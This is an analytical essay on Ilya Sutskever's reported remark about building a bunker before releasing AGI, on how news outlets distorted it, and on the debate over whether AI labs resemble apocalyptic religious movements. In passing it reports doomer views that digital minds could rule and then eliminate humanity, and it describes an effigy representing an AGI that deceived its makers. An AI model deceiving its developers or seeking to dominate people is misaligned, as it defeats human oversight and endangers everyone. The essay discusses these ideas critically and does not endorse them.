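# OpenAI's reported "bunker before AGI" remark and the comparison of AI labs to apocalyptic movements

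## What Sutskever reportedly said about a bunker, and how it was retold

In the summer of 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, reportedly told a group of new researchers that the company would build a bunker before it released artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI means, roughly, AI that matches or exceeds people across most tasks. The journalist Karen Hao reported the remark in The Atlantic in May 2025, in an article adapted from her book *Empire of AI*, and other outlets soon repeated it. Critics who argue that AI companies resemble religious movements awaiting the end of the world have since often cited it.

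The versions in circulation disagree about who heard the remark and what the bunker was for, so the original wording matters. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* reprints Hao's Atlantic passage at length. Sutskever is explaining a plan to the new researchers and begins a sentence with "Once we all get into the bunker". One of them interrupts to ask what bunker he means. "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI," Sutskever replies. Hao then writes that such a powerful technology would surely become "an object of intense desire for governments ...", and that the core scientists working on it would need protection. Sutskever adds that going into the bunker will of course be "optional". Hao's account of the conversation ends there, and she does not report what was supposed to happen once everyone was in the bunker.

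### The company, the scientist and the religious terms

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit with the stated goal of ensuring that AGI would benefit humanity. Its charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work". Other definitions differ because, as Hao told Drilled, scientists have no consensus on what human intelligence is, so people disagree about what it would mean for a machine to reach it. A promise to build something "before we release AGI" therefore has no agreed date. By 2023 the company was best known for ChatGPT, a chatbot released in late 2022 that gained 100 million users in under two months.

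Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and sat on its board. He earned his doctorate under Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and they were two of the three creators of AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that set off much of the modern interest in the field. At OpenAI he played a key part in building the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. Fortune (2023) reported that his attention had since moved to the dangers of superintelligence, AI that outmatches people altogether, which he distinguished from AGI and thought could arrive within ten years. Hao writes that by 2023 he was spending half his time on safety, after years of spending most of it on making the systems more capable.

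People around Sutskever told Hao that he seemed to be both a "boomer" and a "doomer". In Hao's usage, boomers expect AGI to bring utopia and doomers expect it to destroy humanity. *Gods and Demons* (2025), the tenth chapter of her book, describes the two as rival camps in Silicon Valley, so it was unusual to belong to both.

Discussions of the remark often use three religious terms. In some Christian teaching, the rapture is the moment at the end of the age when God takes believers up to heaven. A belief is apocalyptic if the people who hold it expect the present order of the world to end soon and another to replace it. A millenarian movement is a group organised around the belief that an imminent, total transformation will save its members or humanity. A person can hold an apocalyptic belief without belonging to a millenarian movement.

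### Who told Hao what

The Atlantic passage reads as a single scene, but Hao assembled it from several sources, and they support different parts of it.

The dialogue comes from one person, whom Hao describes as a researcher who was present. She does not name the researcher or anyone else at the meeting. Two other sources told her that Sutskever commonly mentioned such a bunker, but she does not say whether either of them attended this meeting. She also writes that by the middle of 2023 he had begun to speak of the idea "more regularly", which suggests that some colleagues already knew of it. The only source she names in this part of the story is Hinton, whom she cites on the separate point that Sutskever had come to think AGI was imminent.

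The explanation about governments is harder to attribute. It takes up two sentences between two direct quotations, without quotation marks or a "he said", the way novelists often present a character's thoughts. Most likely the researcher told Hao that this was Sutskever's argument and she condensed it. She could also have drawn it from other people who knew his thinking, or supplied the connecting logic herself. Nothing else in the passage explains what the bunker was for, so the claim that Sutskever wanted to protect his scientists from states that coveted their work depends on Hao's paraphrase.

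The researcher told Hao that a group of people, Sutskever among them, believed that "building AGI will bring about a rapture", adding, "Literally, a rapture". Hao does not quote Sutskever using the word, or the researcher connecting it to the bunker. She sets the two side by side and leaves the reader to connect them. The connection is awkward because the rapture in Christian teaching is the believers' rescue, and a believer would have no reason to hide from it underground. If the researcher chose the word with care, it describes a hope at least as much as a fear. It may equally have been simply the closest strong word for the end of the world as we know it.

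### The reporting behind the passage

Hao told Democracy Now! that she was the first journalist to profile OpenAI, spending three days inside the company in 2019 for a piece that MIT Technology Review published in 2020. The programme's host, Amy Goodman, suggested that Hao had since expected something like a total ban on employees talking to her, and Hao agreed. People who did talk to her therefore had a reason to stay anonymous.

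Hao's Atlantic article draws on interviews with more than 90 current and former OpenAI employees, including executives. Hendrix, who interviewed her for Tech Policy Press, said she conducted 300 interviews with around 260 people for the book. About 40 of those people were current or former employees of Microsoft, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Scale AI. *An Excerpt from Empire of AI* also describes her meetings with data workers in Kenya and Colombia and activists in Chile. This is extensive reporting and a reason to trust her account of OpenAI in general, but she cites only three people for the bunker remark.

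She is also arguing a case against the AI companies. In the same excerpt, she likens the leading ones to colonial empires and calls AGI "largely rhetorical", an excuse for OpenAI to keep seeking wealth and power. Her chapter titles include "Divine Right", "Ascension" and "The Two Prophets". Given that imagery, she had good reason to pick the bunker remark out of hundreds of hours of interviews and put the rapture remark next to it. This may help explain why the two quotations appear so close together, but it is no reason to doubt that the researcher said what she quotes.

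OpenAI has neither confirmed nor disputed the story in any reply to the book. Hao told Big Think in late 2025 that the company "has not responded at all". Shortly before the book was published, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that people should read the two forthcoming books about him that he had taken part in. Hao's book, the third about him due out, was not one of them.

Sutskever's silence is hard to interpret. In *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker*, a Fortune article, Hetzner and Ivanova (2025) wrote that neither he nor OpenAI had answered a request for comment "out of normal hours". Fortune posted the story at 7:50 a.m. New York time, or 4:50 a.m. in San Francisco, so the lack of a reply is weak evidence that he refused to comment, and it is not an admission. Windows Central's *OpenAI scientists wanted "a doomsday bunker" before AGI surpasses human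 intelligence* says he declined to comment but doesn't indicate who asked him.

It is unclear whether he was joking, and neither of these articles quotes a colleague on the question. His reported words fit a deadpan joke about as well as a sincere proposal, and the assurance that nobody would have to go into the bunker is funny whether or not he meant it to be. He returned to the subject, but people repeat their jokes, so that doesn't settle the question. However, the researcher who was there evidently thought Sutskever's beliefs about AGI were sincere, and Hao describes him as consumed by thoughts of an impending transformation. On balance, he was probably at least partly serious, though it is unclear how literally he meant a physical bunker.

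### What the retellings changed

The Atlantic itself gave the bunker some prominence by using Sutskever's sentence about building one as one of at least two headlines for the article. The other headline, which survives in Briefly's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Turned on Sam Altman*, describes the article better, since it is mainly about the board's short-lived removal of Altman in November 2023. Outlets that picked up the story repeated the bunker remark and omitted most of the rest. They relied on Hao's reporting and cited no sources of their own for the remark, so any differences from her version are alterations, not new evidence.

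Hetzner and Ivanova stayed closest to the original. They kept the concern about governments but introduced it with "Sutskever reasoned", which presents Hao's unattributed sentences as an argument Sutskever stated. They also called the bunker a "doomsday" shelter. That word does not appear in the exchange, and it suggests the threat was a catastrophe rather than the covetous governments in Hao's paraphrase.

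In Futurism's *OpenAI's Top Scientist Wanted to "Build a Bunker Before We Release AGI"*, Al-Sibai joined the two halves of Sutskever's answer into one continuous speech, dropping the sentences about governments that had stood between them. Al-Sibai also wrote that two other people "present for the exchange" had confirmed that he mentioned a bunker, whereas Hao had written that two other sources confirmed he commonly mentioned one. This change gives the scene three witnesses instead of one and omits the more interesting fact that he kept bringing the subject up.

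Some retellings left out the governments and used the researcher's word "rapture" to explain the bunker instead. NDTV's *OpenAI Co-Founder's Doomsday Bunker Plan for AGI Apocalypse Revealed* (2025) opens by saying that the shelter would protect OpenAI's top researchers if the release of AGI set off an end-of-the-world "rapture". Windows Central also has the researchers sheltering from a rapture, and later mentions AGI's potential "to rapture humanity". Both articles turn a colleague's description of what some people believed into Sutskever's reason for wanting a bunker. Both also change the setting from a talk to new researchers to a meeting of "key scientists", which makes it sound more like a planning session.

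Vice's *Openai's Top Scientists Wanted to 'Build a Bunker' Before Releasing Agi* went further than the others. In its version, the researcher asks whether Sutskever is serious, and he reaffirms the plan. In Hao's, the researcher only repeats the words "the bunker" as a question, which leaves open whether Sutskever was serious. Vice's headline, like Windows Central's, attributes the wish to several scientists, and the article insists that the believers meant a literal rapture. It ends by saying that Sutskever, now gone from OpenAI, will always have his bunker. This was presumably a joke, but a reader could come away believing that somebody had built one.

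These changes mostly remove a worldly motive, add a religious one, and increase the number of people involved. Careless copying probably explains more of this than any wish to mislead, because a scientist hiding from the apocalypse he is about to cause makes a better story than one worried about foreign intelligence services. Readers can also arrive at the religious interpretation even when a retelling keeps the worldly motive. Slashdot's post includes the lines about governments, but one commenter under it called Sutskever both a genius and a crazy person and asked, "A computer program bringing about a rapture? Bunkers?"

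### How much the remark can support

The sourcing gives fair grounds to believe that Sutskever talked repeatedly about a bunker. Three people told a well-connected reporter that he did, a major magazine printed it, and months passed without OpenAI disputing it. Sutskever was a co-founder who ran the company's research and had a vote on its board, so his telling new staff to expect a bunker suggests that a person could say such things openly at OpenAI in 2023 without losing standing.

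Hao's account gives little evidence that the bunker was a company plan. She writes that Sutskever "laid out a plan", but the passage mentions no site or budget and names no other executive who supported the idea. The "we" in his sentence could mean OpenAI, its core scientists, or the people he hoped would follow him. The researcher's interruption shows that at least one new employee had never heard of the bunker. Nothing in Hao's account suggests that anyone began to build it, and Sutskever left the company within a year of the attempt to remove Altman.

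The claim about a group of believers in a rapture matters most for the comparison with religion, but it has the thinnest support in the passage. It comes from one anonymous researcher, who was describing other people's convictions and apparently did not share them. Hao's two additional sources backed up the talk of a bunker, but she does not report that they agreed about the rapture. The anecdote does not establish how many people belonged to the group, who they were apart from Sutskever, or whether they would have accepted the description.

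## The case that AI labs resemble apocalyptic religious movements

Critics were comparing AI companies to religions well before the bunker story appeared, and their evidence goes beyond one anonymous researcher's talk of a rapture. Hao describes how believers in AGI talk and what some of them did at company events. Scholars trace the ideas to popular science books published decades before OpenAI existed. These critics make different claims, and some draw much weaker conclusions than others.

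### Hao's argument about belief

Hao calls the movements around AGI "quasi-religious". She explained why in a May 2025 interview with Democracy Now!, which rebroadcast it in July 2026 as *Journalist Karen Hao on Sam Altman, OpenAI & the “Quasi-Religious” Push*. She argues that there is no scientific evidence that anyone can build AGI, so people who feel sure that it is coming soon must be relying on belief, and that they call it a belief themselves. When OpenAI adopted the goal, she says, scientists looked down on the term, and the company attracted a small group who already held the belief. In Scientific American's *OpenAI's Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*, she describes the belief that, if development continues along one particular path, "a kind of AI god is going to emerge" and solve all of humanity's problems.

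She also cites an early 2025 survey in which, she says, roughly 75 percent of long-standing researchers not paid by the industry thought the field was not on the path to AGI. That is a good reason to distrust anyone who called AGI a certainty. It is weaker support for the charge that belief in AGI rests on faith, because a sizeable minority did not share the majority's doubts, which makes this a scientific disagreement. AI has also changed a great deal since the survey.

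In Hao's account, boomers and doomers are two factions of a single faith. Both believe that AGI is possible and close, and both conclude that they must control it themselves rather than leave decisions about it to a democratic process. An early example she gave Big Think was OpenAI's 2019 announcement of its language model GPT-2. The company at first declined to release the model, citing the danger of misuse, and many outside experts dismissed the warning as a publicity stunt. Hao eventually concluded that this was the company's first clash between the two camps. Even the doomers, who led the decision, wanted OpenAI to advance quickly, but without releasing anything, so that it would have time to make the model safe. The boomers saw no reason to withhold the technology and resented being criticized for it.

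Hao says that when she asks people in both camps exactly how the future they expect will come about, they cannot explain it. One boomer told her, his eyes wide, that after AGI "everything becomes perfect". She asked how it would feed people who have no food now. He wasn't sure, but thought it could give the middle class more economic opportunity. When she asked how, he said AGI would create trillions of dollars of value and "we can just give them cash payouts". She asked who would pay, and through what institutions. She concluded that the logic does not hold when somebody tests it.

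The man in the exchange expected perfection but had not thought about how the poor would get any of it, and it is fair to call that faith. But he was one person, and how wealth is shared has no bearing on whether anyone can build AGI. The doomers gave Hao a fuller answer. They told her that the human brain is entirely computational, so enough data and computing power will eventually reproduce its intelligence. Digital minds would improve much faster than people because they would share what they learn perfectly, while people often misunderstand one another. These minds would become a superior species, which might rule humanity and then get rid of it. Hao regards this as belief too, since it all depends on an unproven view of the brain. Still, unlike the boomer, the doomers offered a chain of premises that a critic can attack one at a time.

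Hao told Big Think that she originally took the talk of utopia and extinction for "simply rhetoric", stories that the companies fed to the public to consolidate their power. She changed her mind after interviewing people whose voices trembled as they described AI going rogue within a couple of years and killing them and everyone they loved. She compares the process to *Dune*, Frank Herbert's novel about a messiah, with the people who made up the myths eventually becoming fervent believers themselves.

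She has also followed some OpenAI employees for years and seen their beliefs shift dramatically after they joined. By her account, newcomers adopt the conviction because everyone they speak to from day to day shares it, and many of those people are brilliant colleagues whose judgement they have good reason to respect. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025 and the public grew more sceptical, she saw the developers' conviction strengthen.

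The trembling voices are strong evidence that the talk was not only marketing. They are weaker evidence that it was religious, because people also tremble at dangers they have good reason to fear.

### The chants, the effigy and Altman's saying

The best-known stories of ritual at OpenAI come from "Inside the Chaos at OpenAI", which Hao and Charlie Warzel published in The Atlantic in November 2023, days after the board fired Altman. They interviewed ten current and former employees, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Saga at OpenAI*. They reported that Sutskever constantly repeated "Feel the AGI", meaning that the company was close to its goal, and that he led staff in chanting it at the 2022 holiday party. Employees who had worked with him said he had begun to behave like a spiritual leader.

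The same Atlantic article, citing two people familiar with the event, described a leadership retreat at which Sutskever burned a wooden effigy he had commissioned from a local artist. Business Insider's *OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever once burned a wooden effigy* (2023) repeats the article's explanation that the figure represented an "unaligned" AI, one that does not pursue the aims its makers intended, and that the fire symbolised OpenAI's dedication to building AI in humanity's interest. In Hao's later book, the effigy represents an AGI that had seemed well behaved but turned out to be deceiving its makers.

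These stories are better evidence than the rapture remark, because they concern what a leader of the company did in front of colleagues. The effigy story also has a moral plot, in which OpenAI destroys a false and dangerous being. But people often put on performances at holiday parties and retreats, and a sales team can chant a slogan without being a religious movement. How many people took the ceremonies seriously matters more than the ceremonies, and neither story shows that.

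Hao opens her book with a saying from Altman's blog, which she dates to 2013, two years before OpenAI began. In *Successful people*, Altman wrote that successful people create companies, more successful people create countries, and "the most successful people create religions". He had heard the saying from Qi Lu, then a Microsoft executive, and did not know its original source. Altman added that the most successful founders have a mission to make "something closer to a religion", and eventually discover that a company is the simplest way to do it.

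On Democracy Now!, Hao quoted the saying with "build" in place of "create" and paraphrased Altman's comment as saying that the best way to build a religion is to build a company. Her version sounds more like instructions than the original does. Altman ends his post by turning to business, writing that big companies rarely come from "pivots", or changes of plan, and that founders' sense of mission is most of the reason.

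The post still helps Hao's case. By her account, Altman knew when he planned OpenAI that he could not match Google's money or head start, so he made the lab a nonprofit with a compelling mission that would attract talent and public goodwill. He had already written about companies as something like religions, so he would have understood how devotion could help him recruit. But Hao told Scientific American that she found it "really hard" to say whether Altman is a believer or has merely found the beliefs politically useful.

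### Geraci's "Apocalyptic AI"

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, saw apocalyptic theology in AI years before OpenAI existed. *Apocalyptic AI* (2008) compared popular science books about robots and intelligent machines with early Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world. He developed the argument in a book and in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010). His main examples are the books of Hans Moravec, a roboticist, and Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who popularised Moravec's ideas.

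The ancient texts, among them the Book of Revelation and the letters of Paul, describe a world in which evil dominates and good people suffer. In these texts, God will soon defeat evil and establish a new kingdom. Human bodies are tainted with sin and cannot live there, so the faithful will receive glorified, angelic bodies and live forever. All of this is certain to happen because God has planned it.

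Geraci argues that Moravec and Kurzweil keep this structure and put technology in God's place. They divide mind from body and treat the mind as the part that matters. To them, the body learns slowly, forgets quickly and then dies, and Moravec thinks the worst thing about dying is the "wanton loss of knowledge and function". These writers are therefore as alienated by biological life as the ancient ones were by evil. Their remedy is progress in computing, which they expect to be exponential and inevitable. They predict that machines will soon overtake human intelligence, and that at about the same time people will learn to copy their minds into machines. The copied minds will live for ever as software in a virtual world. They will simulate the dead accurately enough to count as resurrecting them, and spread outwards until the whole universe is capable of thought.

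Even the order of events matches. Geraci and Robinson (2019) note in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* that in Christian tradition, Jesus reigns on earth for a thousand years before the earth's final destruction, when God creates the New Jerusalem. The AI writers likewise expect technology to produce an earthly paradise before machines overthrow biological life.

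Geraci thinks the resemblance exists because these hopes grew out of apocalyptic ideas so widespread in Western culture that even writers who reject God absorb them. He contrasts the West with Japan, where Shinto and Buddhist traditions allow objects to be sacred and where Shinto priests performed rituals when factories installed their first industrial robots. The two cultures differ in too many other ways for the contrast to prove causation, but it does suggest that thinking about robotics does not inevitably lead to the idea of uploading one's mind and leaving the body behind.

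Geraci borrows the term "authentic fake" from the historian of religions David Chidester. It describes fraudulent practices that still serve real religious functions, such as giving people a sense of transcendence, a purpose and a community. Geraci also thinks such beliefs affect funding. Congress invited Kurzweil to speak in favour of a nanotechnology bill that became law in 2003, and Geraci credits advocacy by Kurzweil and others with doubling federal spending on the field. Kurzweil later helped found Singularity University, which was based at a NASA research park and partly funded by Google. About 1,200 people applied for the 40 places on its first graduate programme.

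Geraci's evidence, however, comes mostly from books and their readers. He concedes that Western robotics research mostly does not depend on the promises, and when he visited the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon, where Moravec had worked, many people told him they had never discussed them. Anyone who applies his argument to today's AI companies needs to show that the people inside them hold such beliefs.

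According to *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026), millenarian stories usually begin with a corrupted world and a prophecy, move through tribulation to a threat against humanity's survival, and end with rescue by a higher power and a utopia. In the AI version, the tribulation is mass unemployment and social upheaval, the threat is a superintelligence with the wrong goals, and the rescuer is the researcher who works out how to give it the right ones. The bunker fits this story better than it fits the word "rapture", because people who expect a tribulation have a reason to take shelter from it. Thelot also argues that the people saved will be those who can afford and reach the technology, and Sutskever's bunker would similarly have had places for OpenAI's core scientists.

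### TESCREAL and its denominations

The philosopher Émile Torres tries to supply the link between these ideas and the companies. In 2023 Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru introduced the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements that, they argue, drive the race to build AGI. Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* goes through them in turn:

- **Transhumanism**, which Torres regards as the core, seeks to overcome the limits of the body, the mind and the lifespan through technology.
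- **Extropianism** was a 1990s community that discussed AI, mind uploading and civilisation on many planets.
- **Singularitarianism** holds that the singularity, the moment when AI surpasses human intelligence, would be good and that people should help bring it about.
- **Cosmism** looks forward to humans merging with technology. One of its proponents, Ben Goertzel, predicted "scientific 'future magic'" in a passage that Globaia quotes.
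- **Rationalism** formed around LessWrong, a forum for improving human reasoning. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues that superintelligent AI will kill everyone if anyone builds it.
- **Effective altruism** applies a similar style of reasoning to ethics and charity.
- **Longtermism** grew out of effective altruism and makes improving the distant future a key moral priority.

Torres calls the bundle a "secular religion". It promises immortality, a paradise without suffering and, through the settlement of space, "a heaven in the literal heavens". Torres compares the singularity to the rapture and visions of an AI apocalypse to the last judgment. People who die too early can have their bodies frozen in the hope of resurrection. After leaving an evangelical upbringing, Torres found that transhumanism filled "a religion-shaped hole". They wrote alongside prominent transhumanists in the early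 2010s and now call themself an "ardent apostate". This history makes Torres well informed about both sides of the comparison, but probably not neutral.

Torres links these ideas to the companies through people and money. Altman has said that Yudkowsky got many people interested in AGI and was critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman has put tens of millions of dollars into longevity research and written that humans will be the first species "to design our own descendants". Former OpenAI researchers, many with ties to effective altruism, founded the rival lab Anthropic with money from backers in the same movement, and Torres calls it "essentially an EA company". These connections show that the ideas reached the founders of major labs and mattered to some of them. They are much weaker evidence of what the thousands of people who now work there believe. Critics also consider the acronym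 too broad to be useful.

Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain who wrote *Tech Agnostic*, reaches a similar view from the disputes over AI development. Doomers such as Yudkowsky want to shut it down, while effective accelerationists want it to be fast and unregulated. Torres thinks the two sides disagree mainly about timing, since both hope to see a civilisation that spans galaxies. Epstein compares their disputes to skirmishes between "sects or denominations", each so sure of itself that its view of AI "justifies almost anything". The most useful support comes from Ozy Brennan, a rationalist writer who opposes the TESCREAL idea. Brennan told Religion News Service that what Lutherans hate most is "a different kind of Lutheran", and regularly goes to parties where about half the guests think the other half are driving humanity extinct.

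### A conspiracy theory or a cult

The journalist Will Douglas Heaven (2025), in *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, compares belief in AGI to a conspiracy theory. He notes the desire for transcendence that Geraci and Torres describe, but he focuses on why the belief is so hard to refute. AGI has no precise definition, so its supporters can always move the date or change what would count as success. Believers feel they have seen a truth hidden from everyone else. The idea also draws money and talent away from more tangible problems and serves the financial interests of the companies that promote it. Heaven's account gives more weight to the profit motive than Torres's does, and it does not depend on believers expecting paradise.

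People in the industry also use the religious label, generally against each other. In April 2026 a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's home in San Francisco. The suspect had worried that AI would cause human extinction and had cited Yudkowsky's influence, and his parents and lawyer said he had a history of mental illness. On the day of the attack, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who favours rapid AI development, posted a photograph of Charles Manson on X and wrote that "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult" bore moral and legal responsibility for their followers' violence. AI safety advocates, including Yudkowsky, had overwhelmingly condemned the attack.

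Hao, Torres and Epstein apply the religious comparison to both optimists and pessimists, while Andreessen applied it only to his opponents, to blame them for a crime. His post is better evidence of how bitter the dispute has become than of what AI safety advocates believe.

### Three separate claims

"AI is a religion" can mean that the language is religious, that the community works like a sect, or that the belief is unfounded. Each of these could be true without the others.

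The claim about language has the most support. Kurzweil called his own work a "spiritual quest", Altman compared founding a company to founding a religion, and a researcher at OpenAI used the word "rapture". Geraci shows that the plot is similar as well as the vocabulary. He says his analysis holds whether or not the predictions are plausible.

Critics who say the community works like a sect need evidence of how people join, what happens to doubters, and how far members will go for the cause. Hao's observation of employees whose convictions changed after they were hired is the most direct evidence. Brennan's parties, the chants and the effigy also provide some evidence, although a closed and fervent group can still be right about its subject.

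Hao and Heaven both argue that the belief is unfounded. Testing that claim means examining what AI systems can do and how good the arguments are about what comes next. Thelot argues instead that the warnings about AI should matter less to policy because they resemble old prophecies. But Thelot's own example of a secular apocalypse is an asteroid that scientists divert at the last second, and an asteroid could be approaching even if the people tracking it sounded like prophets.

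## The case that the comparison misleads

The only reason Hao gives for the bunker is protection from governments that would want AGI for themselves. On this reading, Sutskever wanted shelter from other people rather than the end of the world.

### A shelter from other people

A bunker would be nearly useless against a hostile superintelligence, the danger doomers fear most, because the superintelligence would soon get through it. A bunker makes more sense as shelter during a short, turbulent period around the release of AGI, when a few scientists would understand a technology that every state wanted.

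Governments did come to see AGI as a prize. The political scientist Henry Farrell writes in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* (2025) that prominent people in the Biden administration expected AI to start improving itself soon, and that this was the main reason the United States denied China the most advanced chips. Shortly before stepping down as national security adviser, Jake Sullivan warned of what would follow if China controlled AI's "potentially god-like powers". A scientist who expected governments to think this way had an ordinary reason to worry about his safety.

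Rich people in Silicon Valley also prepare for disasters that have nothing to do with AI. The BBC's *Tech billionaires seem to be doom prepping. Should we all be worried?* describes Mark Zuckerberg's compound in Hawaii, which is to include an underground shelter with its own energy and food supplies. Zuckerberg has denied that it is a doomsday bunker and compared it to a basement. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman has claimed that about half of the super-wealthy have some form of "apocalypse insurance", often a house in New Zealand.

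Altman described his supplies to Tad Friend for a 2016 profile in The New Yorker, which SFist (2016) quoted at length. He had guns, gold, antibiotics, batteries, water, gas masks from the Israeli military and potassium iodide, which protects the thyroid from radioactive iodine. He also had land in Big Sur, California, that he could fly to. His backup plan for a pandemic was to go with the investor Peter Thiel to Thiel's house in New Zealand. His list of possible catastrophes included hostile AI, an engineered virus and a nuclear war over scarce resources. Fortune (2023) lists prepping and racing cars among the hobbies he took up while running the startup incubator Y Combinator.

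Altman explained in an email to Business Insider that most of the friends with whom he discussed such things did not think the world was going to end, but saw "some tiny amount of tail risk worth planning for". A tail risk is an extreme but unlikely outcome. People buy fire insurance without expecting a fire, and by the same reasoning Altman's gas masks are little evidence that he expects an apocalypse.

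Sutskever's bunker is harder to explain as insurance. Altman was preparing for events he thought unlikely and that other people would cause, whereas Sutskever, by Hao's account, was preparing for something he expected his own company to do. The security reading explains what the bunker was for, but a person with a sensible plan for surviving the end of the present order can still be expecting that end.

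The writer Douglas Rushkoff, who has spent time with billionaires planning for doomsday, told BBC Science Focus that desire drives them as much as fear, because many of them like the idea of living apart in a bunker or a space station. That desire is closer than fear to the religious hope of being among the saved, although Rushkoff was talking about rich preppers in general, not Sutskever.

### Warnings that sound like prophecy

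Dismissing a warning about AI because it sounds like the Book of Revelation is similar to the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a belief by its origin instead of by the reasons for and against it. Suppose a preacher has used Revelation to predict the end of the world every year since 1950. In October 1962, he warns that fire may soon consume America's cities. His method is worthless, but the danger is real because Soviet missiles are in Cuba. Someone who dismissed the danger because the preacher got the idea from Revelation would be committing the genetic fallacy.

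The sociologist James Hughes addresses this problem in *Millennial Tendencies in Response to Apocalyptic Threats*, a chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Hughes accepts most of the comparison. He finds the promise of a saved elect in Moravec's writing, and he notes that some people already called the singularity the "Techno-rapture". But he also distinguishes fear of nuclear war, which could really happen, from fear based on supernatural prophecy, and he calls the anxiety during the Cuban missile crisis "entirely warranted".

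Hughes's most useful example is the Y2K bug. Older software stored years as two digits, and in the late 1990s some writers warned that computers would read 2000 as 1900 and shut down power plants and air traffic control. Some Christians took the bug as a sign of the end times, and some secular people bought generators, guns and food, but these reactions didn't show whether the code was faulty. Meanwhile, hundreds of thousands of engineers rewrote the old code, as part of an effort that cost hundreds of billions of dollars worldwide. Little happened on 1 January 2000. Hughes reports that many analysts credit the repairs, though whether all the spending was necessary remains controversial.

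He also gives a case where that mood may have misled people. In 2005 Kurzweil and Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems who had become frightened of new technologies, jointly condemned the publication of the 1918 influenza virus's genome. They thought it could be used to make a weapon. Within about a year, a team at the US National Institutes of Health had used the genome to develop a vaccine against the strain. The danger was real, but Kurzweil and Joy had given too little weight to what defenders could do with the same information.

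Hughes therefore treats the resemblance as a reason to check for four errors: too much optimism, too much pessimism, the fatalist belief that nothing anyone does will matter, and the messianic belief that one person or group has a unique part to play. These are not always errors, since people are sometimes powerless and individuals sometimes change history. But a plan to shelter one company's core scientists should at least prompt a check for messianic belief.

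Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, answers the charge of religion more bluntly. Atheists have looked for meaning and hope in improving this world since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933, and if working together for a better world makes a community religious, Brennan writes, "I'm all for religion." This is a good reply to anyone who objects to shared purpose itself, but it does not address the more specific parallels Torres draws, such as immortality and a heaven in space.

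Brennan's better argument is that Torres and the longtermists disagree mainly about facts. The longtermist philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance that climate change will cause human extinction at one in a thousand. Brennan thinks a longtermist who worried only about climate change should seriously consider a temporary ban on aeroplanes. Longtermists do not campaign for a ban, because they think other threats, including AI, are more likely to kill everyone. Someone who disagreed about which threats are most likely to do so could keep the whole moral theory and work on climate change instead.

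Torres's own warnings would also fail a test based on how they sound. In a passage Brennan quotes, Torres writes that if advanced technologies keep developing at the current rate, a global catastrophe is "almost certainly a matter of when rather than if". Torres has reasons for thinking so, and readers should judge both Torres's and Yudkowsky's warnings by the reasons behind them.

Still, the origin of a belief can matter. If people would have believed something whatever the evidence, their belief gives an outsider very little reason to think it is true. Farrell points out that Vernor Vinge, Kurzweil and Yudkowsky developed most of these ideas in the 1990s and 2000s, long before anyone had built the models that now seem to confirm them. Hughes cites the technology writer Kevin Kelly's observation that most predictions of electronic transcendence fall within the predictor's own expected lifetime,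 which looks like wishful thinking. Both points are reasons to discount believers' confidence, but neither can show that the belief is false. A forecast made before the evidence also deserves extra credit if it turns out to be right.

### Who belongs to the religion

The religious reading also depends on a group of people sharing a faith. Brennan grants that the TESCREAL label describes something real. Yudkowsky and Andreessen take opposite sides on whether to build AGI, and Andreessen holds people who push for delay responsible for deaths that AI could have prevented. Yet both assume that human minds are not unique and that AI will greatly influence the future. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would seem very similar to a medieval peasant because both take elections and free speech for granted.

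Brennan thinks Torres wrongly treats these shared assumptions as a creed, as though anyone who accepts one of the seven ideas accepts the rest. Many effective altruists worry about advanced AI without wanting to transcend the human body or settle space. Some work on preventing engineered pandemics and give a fifth of their salary to buy malaria nets. Effective altruists use the phrase "getting off the crazy train" to mean refusing to follow an argument once its conclusions become absurd or monstrous, and they disagree about where that happens.

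Even people who expect a great deal from AI disagree widely. Brennan told Religion News Service that Andreessen expects AI to transform the world roughly as the internet did, whereas many safety advocates think it could kill everyone or make them immortal. The effective accelerationists declared "no affinity for biological humans" on an early website. Brennan objects to Torres's claim that Yudkowsky favours extinction, and calls him "one of the most profoundly anti-death people I have ever met". Their dispute is partly about whether a digital copy of a person would still be that person. Torres thinks that even the best outcome of the AGI race would eliminate our species, while Brennan does not accept that becoming an upload would be a kind of death.

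Brennan also finds little sign of fanaticism in what these people do. Torres criticises them for raising funds, taking part in government, advising one another on how to talk to journalists and courting influential supporters, but Brennan argues that every social movement does these things. This is a fair answer to Torres's evidence, though Brennan belongs to the community and has reasons to see it as normal.

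Seth Lazar, a philosopher who works on machine intelligence at the Australian National University, told Religion News Service that the TESCREAL account is "highly polemical" and ignores many other strands in the history of AI. He also accused Gebru and Torres of using social media to attack anyone who disagreed with them, which he thinks explains why few scholars have engaged seriously with the account. Torres replied that the term is relatively new, that people are using it more often, and that the danger posed by the movement gives critics good reason to be upset. This answers the complaint about tone but not the one about history, since a researcher can come to AI through statistics, robotics or a wish to build useful products without any contact with extropians.

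Torres has also denied calling every effective altruist a TESCREAList, and excludes those who care only about global poverty or animal welfare. This narrower claim is easier to defend, but it means that an employee's links to effective altruism are not enough to show what the employee believes about AGI.

Disagreement alone does not defeat the comparison, since members of the same religion also disagree. Hughes explains that premillennialist Christians expect the world to get worse until God intervenes and generally think people cannot affect the timing, while post-millennialist Christians think people must first achieve certain things on earth. But a label that covers both Andreessen and Yudkowsky cannot be used to predict whether a given member will want to build AGI or ban it. It describes what the two sides both assume better than it explains what either does.

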